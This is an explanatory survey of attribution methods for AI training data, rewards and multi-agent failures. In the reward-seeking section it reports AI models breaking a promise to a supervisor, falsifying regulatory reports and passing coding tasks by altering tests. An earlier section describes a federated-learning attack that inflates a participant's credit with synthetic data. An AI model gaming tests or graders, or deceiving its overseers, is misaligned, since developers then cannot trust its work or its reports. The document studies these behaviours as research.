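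Anyone designing a payment scheme also has to decide whether to divide shares by company or by document. Suppose one company owns one of ten copies of a document and another owns the other nine. If shares are divided by company, each gets ½, because either company's data is enough alone to produce the effect. If they are divided by document, the second company gets 9/10, so paying by document rewards owners for duplicating their data.

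*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a subtler way to gain credit in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. In each round, every participant trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates. The server can also estimate each participant's Shapley value.

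The attacker in the experiments was the lowest-ranked of ten participants. It used an image generator to make a small batch of synthetic examples, mostly from classes missing from its real data, and tuned them so that its update pointed in the direction the shared model was already moving. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its share of the credit rose from 0.055 to 0.168 and its rank from tenth to second. The shared model's accuracy rose from 76.8 to 77.6 per cent.

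Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the attacker ranked between second and seventh, and accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. Leave-one-out scores were vulnerable to the same manipulation. A common defence that discards unusual updates caught the attacker less often than random guessing would have.

Some of this credit may be deserved, since the synthetic examples did fill gaps in the data. But a hospital consortium that pays for records of rare conditions does not want to pay for generated ones. The attack most helped participants with little useful data, while those already ranked near the top gained little. Anyone who pays by attribution score should therefore also inspect the data, which is difficult in federated learning because the data stay private.

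### Filtering the data and training again

The most direct way to measure a group's effect is to train a model without that group and compare it with one trained on all the data. Researchers have done this for two kinds of safety-relevant data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the main training data. Another used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

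The researchers had trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50 per cent on a public four-choice test of the relevant knowledge. However, a model can score 46 per cent on that test by always choosing the longest answer. On a stricter version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

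In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about AI makes it behave like the AI described. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline and kept the same architecture. Their filter removed discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, which made up 9.3 per cent of the main training data. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, so random choice would give 50 per cent. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the researchers had written synthetic documents to match only the first.

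| Training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI discussion lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points. These are large effects, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as negative, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stories about bad AI. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so their error bars reflect variation in question wording but not random variation between training runs.

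The results also don't divide the 45 per cent rate of misaligned choices into separate contributions. Removing AI discussion lowered the rate by 14 points and adding aligned documents lowered it by 36, for a total of 50, which is more than the original rate. Doing both worked about as well as adding the aligned documents alone. A developer who wants to reduce misaligned choices should therefore consider adding data before removing any, even though the removal experiment is better evidence of whether existing AI discussion did harm.

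One effect reversed after all the models went through the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. The model trained with extra misaligned documents had been the worst on the first set of scenarios, but after fine-tuning it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. Whatever the reason, an auditor who wants to explain a deployed model has to compare models after the full training process.

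Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A behaviour can have sources outside the filtered data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators produced some unsafe images even when their training data contained none. A safer text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, reduced the share of unsafe images to 9.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on only safe images then made every version less safe.

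The group tested in such an experiment also depends on what the filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents removes good data too. An auditor should report the filter's rule and what replaced the missing text. Both experiments above repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training text the same.

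### When retraining is worth the cost

Tice and colleagues trained each of their models for about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. A comparison needs at least two models, and training each with five random seeds would take 200,000 hours. The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger.

The expense is justified when the result will guide a decision that is hard to reverse or affects many models, such as releasing a model's weights, which cannot be recalled, or choosing what to exclude from the pretraining data for a whole series of models. An investigation of a single incident rarely needs this measurement, because the developer can usually test a repair directly. A scheme for paying data contributors needs to know each contributor's share, which removing a single group of data does not provide.

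Fine-tuning data take much less compute to test, and the software library *Bergson* can help choose which of them to remove. *Bergson* (2026) describes fine-tuning one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on 130 million tokens, mostly from biology papers, and using MAGIC to score each token's effect on biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these scores raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. Scores for individual tokens can therefore identify a group that matters, even if their sum would be a poor estimate of the group's effect.

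A developer can also screen data before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen (2026) had an AI read fine-tuning datasets and predict what kinds of misalignment they would cause. Removing the examples it flagged improved the resulting models on most multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. Screening can help a developer choose which groups of data to test, but it does not replace testing them.

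For pretraining data, most auditors will have to use a smaller proxy model. A proxy can show that a kind of data can teach a behaviour, and it can compare filters, but it is much less reliable for estimating the size of the effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering tended to hurt larger models more on viral proteins, and restoring their lost ability took more resources, so a small proxy would have underestimated both effects.

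Results on the durability of filtering vary even more. In *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, a filtered model with about a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models had resisted training on 300 million tokens. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so they do not contradict each other, but neither figure would reliably predict the result for a third model. *DETER* warns that its trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous abilities.

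Results are hardest to interpret when a proxy shows no effect. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak to carry out long tasks with tools, so the researchers could measure only which option a model chose. If stories about scheming AI made a capable agent better at hiding its actions, experiments on models of that size could not detect the effect.

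## Tracing behaviour to the rewards used in training

An auditor can find out what a model learned from a group of documents by retraining it without them. But developers usually then train their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training examples and a grader (a program or another model) scores them. A habit learned at this stage may have no source document, so the auditor has to trace it to the rewards.

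### How a reward becomes credit

With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. How strongly it does this depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

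Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of attempts to improve on this, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3. Dozens of correct later actions then receive the same penalty as the mistake. Likewise, if the correct answer happens to contain an odd metaphor, the metaphor also gets an advantage of 1.73.

Credit assignment means working out which actions, or which agents in a team, earned a reward. Some methods answer the marginal question and others the total question.

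### Replacing one agent's action

The difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a)\bigr)$$

Here s is the state of the environment, **u** is the list of all the agents' actions, **u**⁻ᵃ is the same list without agent a's action, and cᵃ is the default action. Dᵃ is a removal effect. The second term does not depend on agent a's action, so any change in that action that raises Dᵃ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

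The method needs an extra simulation for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default action. If a warehouse robot's default is to stand still, it blocks the others when it is in a busy corridor, so almost any movement will look valuable by comparison, even though standing still may seem neutral.

Foerster and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called COMA. They train a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward Q from the state and everyone's actions. In place of a default, they use the average over the actions that the agent might have taken, weighted by its current probability π of taking each:

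$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\,Q\bigl(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\bigr)$$

The counterfactual baseline is the sum of the critic's estimates for each action, weighted by the probability that the agent takes that action. If an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and the critic's estimates are 5 for left and 3 for right, the baseline is 4. Going left then gets a credit of +1 and going right gets −1. The critic's estimates can be wrong for actions the agent has rarely tried. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the agent has tried each action often enough.

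Subtracting the baseline does not change what the agent learns on average. Policy-gradient training multiplies each action's credit by the gradient of the action's log-probability. If b is any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action, its average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_u \pi(u)\,\nabla\log\pi(u)\,b \;=\; b\sum_u \nabla\pi(u) \;=\; b\,\nabla\sum_u \pi(u) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

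The probabilities always sum to 1, so giving every action the same extra credit cannot make one more likely than another.

In the example, let p be the probability of going left. At p = ½, the slope of the log-probability is 2 for left and −2 for right. Without the baseline, the two possible updates are 5 × 2 = 10 and 3 × (−2) = −6, which average 2. With the baseline, they are 1 × 2 = 2 and (−1) × (−2) = 2. The average is still 2, but one sample is now enough to find it.

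The credit for going right changed from +3 to −1, but the average update stayed the same. So even the sign of a credit score in a training log means little without the baseline. COMA's scores also shrink toward zero as a habit forms. Once the agent always goes left, the baseline is 5 and going left earns 0, although going right would still lower the team's reward by 2. An auditor who examined only the credits from the end of training would see scores near zero for the most firmly established habits.

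### Two agents who are each enough

Like other removal effects, difference rewards miss redundancy. Suppose a team receives a reward of 1 if an alarm sounds, and two robots press the button when one press is enough. Each robot's difference reward is then 0. COMA gives the same result, because the critic predicts 1 whatever one robot does, as long as the other presses.

This is correct for training, because neither robot can improve the result by changing its own action. If the second robot pressed only 70 per cent of the time, the first would earn credit in the other 30 per cent of cases.

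But we can't use difference rewards to predict what happens when both robots change. Suppose each press also uses battery power worth 0.1 of reward. The team earns 0.8 when both robots press and 0.9 when only one does, so each robot's difference reward is −0.1. If we added the two scores, we would expect the team to gain 0.2 if both stopped, but it would lose 0.8.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that changing one agent at a time is not enough because cooperating agents are not independent. They set the actions of whole groups to defaults, read the critic's estimate for each group, and compute Shapley values from a random sample of groups. In the case of the two robots, each adds 0.9 if it presses alone and −0.1 if the other has already pressed, so its exact share is 0.4, and the two shares sum to 0.8. The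 total answer is positive, since each robot contributed to the success, but the marginal answer is negative, so either robot should stop pressing if the other continues.

### Shapley credit for the steps of one attempt

The same approach can divide a reward among the successive actions of a single agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces the actions at a chosen set of steps with ones drawn from a baseline policy, then simulates the rest of the attempt. Wherever the simulation reaches the same state and action as the original attempt, it reuses the original random outcome, so that differences in luck at those points don't affect the comparison. The actions' shares sum to the actual return minus the return from a run with every action replaced.

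Training on these shares provably gives the same average update as training on the return. This is because the replaced run carries no information about which action the agent took, a reason similar to COMA's. The shares can still change how quickly the agent learns.

One test checks whether a method can distinguish skill from luck. The agent's first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the reward then depends only on the last action, and the right choice earns 1. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward. The researchers' method correctly gave the last action no credit on the luck branch, and gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. None of the earlier methods tested got both right. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the rewards, their method learned the task more reliably than the others, though several had matched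 or beaten it without noise.

In a second test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while ignoring a small immediate reward. The new method, combined with replay of its most informative attempts, was the only one that kept working beyond 10 steps. But it used 16 simulated runs for every real one, and it lost its advantage once the researchers counted the simulated runs too.

The shares also depend on the baseline policy. In a small maze, the agent collects a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that moves at random, nearly every step gets equal credit. If the baseline is an agent that heads straight for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

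### A removal effect with Shapley's name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. SHARP trains one language model to play several roles, with a planner that splits a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with tools. Each role's reward combines the correctness of the final answer, the validity of its tool calls and a "marginal credit". For worker m in attempt τ, this credit is

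$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the second term comes from masking that worker's part of the attempt. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

The paper gives the full Shapley formula but describes computing it for every agent as intractable, and it calls the single removal an approximation. With four workers, though, that removal accounts for only a quarter of the weight in the Shapley average. As with the robots, two workers who each find the answer independently both get 0, and the planner that assigned them gets no marginal credit either.

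The removal effect seems to work as a training signal. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier method. On one of them, MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 with neither kind of marginal credit, 47.60 with the planner's alone, 48.00 with the workers' alone and 50.76 with both. The two kinds of credit evidently interact, since the joint gain of 3.76 is much larger than the sum of the separate gains of 0.60 and 1.00.

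The same scores are less reliable for identifying which workers were useful. After training, 13 per cent of workers had positive credit and 4 per cent had negative credit, so about 83 per cent had none. The researchers suggest that much of this work may be redundant or neutral, and call for more aggressive pruning. But some of these workers may be backups for one another, so developers should mask them as a group before pruning.

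Computing such credit after the fact requires more than a log. Zhang proves that text records may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden signal is on half the time, and an agent uses server A when it is on and server B when it is off. Every attempt succeeds. One possibility is that A always works and B works only when the signal is off, so choosing A over B raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Another is that B always works and A works only when the signal is on, so choosing A lowers it by the same amount. The logs would be identical in both cases. To tell which is true, the investigator has to restore the state just before the choice, including any hidden state of the environment, and run both actions. The next section covers the same difficulty in assigning blame for failures after deployment.

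### Habits that spread without a reward of their own

Since training reinforces whole answers, a trait can become more common merely because it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for this, which matches one that George Price derived for natural selection in 1970. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, T its average over the model's outputs, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. Then

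$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If 10 per cent of answers contain a certain phrase and a step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely, the average of ω·s is 0.12. Subtracting the original 0.10 gives a rise of 2 percentage points. (Traits in a model's internal activations need a second term, because the same output may produce different activations after the update.)

The test of the formula used a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic, with rewards only for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about the answer. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or absent, it did not, probably because each question had four options and a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. The formula's estimate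 of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The covariance answers a total question, since it accounts for the whole change in a trait over a completed step. Soubki and colleagues stress that it does not forecast later steps. It also cannot separate one reward from another when a developer uses several at once, because ω reflects all of them. Finding the effect of one reward requires training without it.

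### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

The best-documented search for the reward behind a habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing mentions by responses for Nerdy, and then for everything else, gives

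$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

so a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblins as any other.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This percentage does not show how strong the preference was, or whether the grader responded to the words themselves or to other features of playful answers. An easy way to find out which would be to replace "goblin" with a neutral word and score the same answer again, but OpenAI does not describe such a test.

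OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt, and suggested a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs later became examples for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

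OpenAI made three changes, each of which acts at a different point.

| Change | What it acts on | Result that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality, March 2026 | The prompts that users can select | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creature words | What later training reinforces | No separate measurement |
| Filtering creature words from training data | What later models imitate | No separate measurement |

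For the first change, the share of mentions is a good estimate of the effect. If every Nerdy user had switched to the default personality and seen goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent. One user's prompt does not affect another user's response, so the system is additive in this respect.

The share is much less informative about the other two changes. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but goblin mentions rose above their level in GPT-5.4, even when the comparison left out Nerdy responses. Anyone who read 66.7 per cent as the effect of a permanent fix would have expected mentions to fall to about a third of that level. The figure is the share of mentions that appeared under the Nerdy prompt, and the Nerdy reward may also have caused many of the mentions under other prompts.

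GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the rise does not show that removing the reward failed. The rise also does not measure the reward's effect, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the developer prompt in Codex, its coding tool. This suppresses the words but does not remove the model's tendency to use them.

OpenAI does not report a comparison between training runs that differ only in whether they used the Nerdy reward. Without that comparison, the evidence for transfer is good but circumstantial, because some other reward for playful language could have raised creature mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The most informative comparison would have four runs, with and without the reward and with and without the creature words in the fine-tuning data. If either source was enough to sustain the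 habit, removing only one would appear to have no effect. The count of creature mentions should come from new responses without the Nerdy prompt, and all four runs could start from a checkpoint saved before the personality training.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do whatever it expects to score well, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

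The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because models can recognise that as a test. In one trial, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

Changing this one belief turned out to be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies. In one, the grader G prefers feature f and another authority D, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference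 in behaviour the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first tests used features with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each authority rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The documents gave each authority the same amount of text. The authorities included users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should carry little weight in coding.

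To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always pointed to the authority that the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

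They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

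The most important test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
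| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern. Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests. On one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

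These results answer a marginal question about the model's present beliefs. They don't show that 78 per cent of the late checkpoint's broken promises came from reward-seeking. Before the fine-tuning, the checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition, so most of the gap comes from the documents that made it more honest. The trend across checkpoints suggests that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking, but it comes from one run, with no matching run that used a different reward. Redwood's models are better evidence about the cause because each can be compared with its unmodified original.

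A gap near zero is harder to interpret. The two copies differ in what both authorities prefer, so the gap measures the grader's influence minus the other authority's, and two strong but equal influences would cancel. Comparing each authority with the EU law could reveal this. The model may also have failed to recall the documents during the task, which Højmark and colleagues found was common in some of their environments. They had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the fine-tuning had not worked.

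## Locating the step at which a multi-agent run failed

When a team of language-model agents fails a task, the developer usually has a record of one run and must decide which step to repair. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. It is a marginal question because it concerns what change would have made the run succeed, but researchers define the failure step in two ways.

The step at which a multi-agent run failed can be defined as either the **decisive error**, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, or the **point of no return**, which is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

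### A ten-step run with two answers

Suppose a team of agents has to email a client a company's revenue for 2024.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Planner | Divides up the task and finds the annual report |
| 3 | Researcher | Copies the revenue for 2023 by mistake |
| 4–6 | Analyst | Converts the figure to dollars and drafts the email |
| 7 | Verifier | Has the job of checking the figure against the report, but approves the draft |
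| 8–10 | Writer | Formats and sends the email |

The run would have succeeded if the researcher had copied the right figure at step 3, so step 3 is the decisive error and the researcher is the responsible agent. But the verifier could still have caught the mistake after that. Failure became inevitable only at step 7, the verifier's step, so that step is the point of no return.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive error formally. Let R(τ, t) be the run that results from keeping everything before step t of the run τ, replacing the action at t with the right one, and letting the agents continue. Let Z be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

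$$t_{\text{decisive}} = \min\{t : Z(R(\tau,t)) = 1\}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the point of no return. If C(t) is the set of feasible continuations after step t, and τ≤t is the run up to and including that step, then

$$t_{\text{no return}} = \min\{t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \text{ followed by } c) = 0 \text{ for every } c \in C(t)\}$$

If a corrected step counts as a feasible continuation, the decisive error can't come after the point of no return, because every continuation from that point fails, including any that corrects a later step.

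Taken literally, the point of no return is hard to apply to language models because their output is partly random. If the writer would notice the wrong year at step 8 in even one run out of a thousand, failure was not inevitable at step 7. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assigning failures according to the agents' roles. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it.

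*Before the Fall* instead compares the chance of failure after each step with the chance at the start. Of 25 ordinary failures by tool-using agents, 13 had a step partway through after which failure became clearly more likely. Another 5 were failing from the start, and 7 gave unstable results when replayed. The test therefore gave no good reason to single out a step in nearly half of these failures.

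Both definitions remain in use. *ReCast* (2026) looks for the decisive error, while Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a tool that looks for the first unrecoverable step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) combines the two. It instructs the judging model to prefer the earliest step when an error spreads through data, but to break ties in favour of the first step that blocks recovery. Two tools can therefore pick different steps in the same run because their definitions differ, even if neither has misread the run.

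### Reading the log

Who&When (2025), the benchmark that started this line of work, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and tested whether language models could find the decisive error by reading the logs. The highest accuracies were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

Human annotators found the task difficult too. Several of them read the logs independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases and at first disagreed on about 20 per cent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In 9 of these runs, the team had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In 5, it was unclear which of two agents was responsible. For example, an orchestrator (the agent that directs the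 others) told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. In 7, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 per cent of the 15 clear cases and 7 per cent of the 14 uncertain ones. So low scores on this benchmark partly reflect doubtful labels.

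Another cause is that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If a log shows only that the verifier approved the draft, the developer can't tell whether the verifier misread the annual report or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that output-only logs are inadequate for at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three agent systems. Each failure comes with every agent's full input, the system's configuration and an environment for rerunning it. Three annotators marked the responsible agent and the step after which the run could no longer recover. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the final labels when given the correct answer to the task.

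| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the failure step from 17 to 30 per cent, a relative improvement that Chen and colleagues describe as a 76 per cent gain. Most of the gain came from including the agents' inputs. When the model was not given the correct answer, its accuracy on the full trace fell to 59 per cent for the agent and 26 per cent for the step. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, the model found 8 per cent of the failure steps in the first third of a run but 52 per cent of those in the last third. Early planning mistakes may not have visible effects until much later.

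*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) improves results on the Who&When logs by splitting the task between two models. The first lists every small deviation in the run, graphs which steps depended on which, and uses the graph to choose a suspect step. The second searches along the links from that step and estimates how much correcting each step would have improved the final answer.

The table gives the average step accuracy over six models, compared with the best earlier method.

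| Systems in Who&When | Failed runs | Average length | Best earlier method | DCFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled automatically | 126 | 8.7 steps | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Designed by hand | 58 | 51.6 steps | 16.7% | 20.7% |

DCFA takes about five minutes per run, while a single prompt takes about 15 seconds. Its scores are not comparable with those from TraceElephant, which uses different runs and defines the failure step differently. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current models may do better.

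DCFA estimates the effect of corrections without rerunning anything. It writes a corrected version of every step, then has a model predict the outcome if the run had followed the corrected steps up to step i and the original ones afterwards. Step i's score is how much better the predicted outcome is than when only the earlier steps are corrected. This amounts to switching contributors on one at a time in a fixed order, so the scores depend on that order. In the revenue run, if the model predicts the outcomes correctly, step 3 gets all the credit and step 7 gets none, although correcting either step would have prevented the failure. The prediction is also difficult, because the original steps 4 to 6 still contain the old figure.

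### Editing a step and rerunning the system

A replay restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, edits that step and lets the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about what caused a failure need this kind of evidence, because a judge reading a log can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They point out that *Who Broke the System?* defines its failure step by a rerun but has a model estimate the rerun's result from the log.

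The replay has to restore files and databases as well as messages. If the researcher had also saved the wrong figure to a shared database, correcting only the message would create a situation that could never have occurred.

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, splits a run into separate attempts wherever the team made a new plan. For each attempt, a model proposes what went wrong and edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent. DoVer then restarts the system from that point three times. It counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but made little progress.

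| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Diagnoses confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, cases from Who&When | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics problems) | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The remaining diagnoses were partly confirmed, meaning that the reruns made progress but too few succeeded. In one refuted case, DoVer diagnosed that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so it told the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened it in the original run, and the run still failed when the agent opened it again.

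Most of the inconclusive results occurred because agents did not carry out the edited instruction, so the diagnosis was not tested. DoVer still did better than asking a model to criticise and revise the final answer, which fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA cases from Who&When.

TraceElephant's replay is a weaker test. It edits the input to the suspected step, then checks only the next three steps for signs of improvement. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because later problems may cause a long run to fail even after a good correction. The test can show that the step would have gone better, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

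Replay can also produce more reliable labels. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error, a method that has produced 12,326 failures with a known source. Its labels mark the step where the error was inserted, which could differ from the point of no return if a later agent should have caught the error. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on runs labelled using replay and deliberately inserted faults. The model beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

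### Reruns that succeed by luck

A rerun can succeed because the agents happened to do better the second time. Suppose the researcher copies the wrong year in 40 per cent of runs, the verifier misses a wrong figure half the time, and the agents do everything else correctly. The team then fails in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of runs. The table shows how often the team would succeed if the developer restarted the failed run at each step.

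| Restart at | Success without a correction | Success with that step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | 80% | 80% (nothing to correct) |
| Step 3 | 80% | 100% |
| Steps 4–6 | 50% | 50% (nothing to correct) |
| Step 7 | 50% | 100% |
| Steps 8–10 | 0% | 0% (nothing to correct) |

Restarting at step 1 gives the researcher and the verifier another chance, so the run usually succeeds even though the planner did nothing wrong. If a developer made a pointless edit at step 1 and required at least two successes in three reruns, the edit would pass 90 per cent of the time. The developer should also rerun from the same point without the edit and compare the two success rates.

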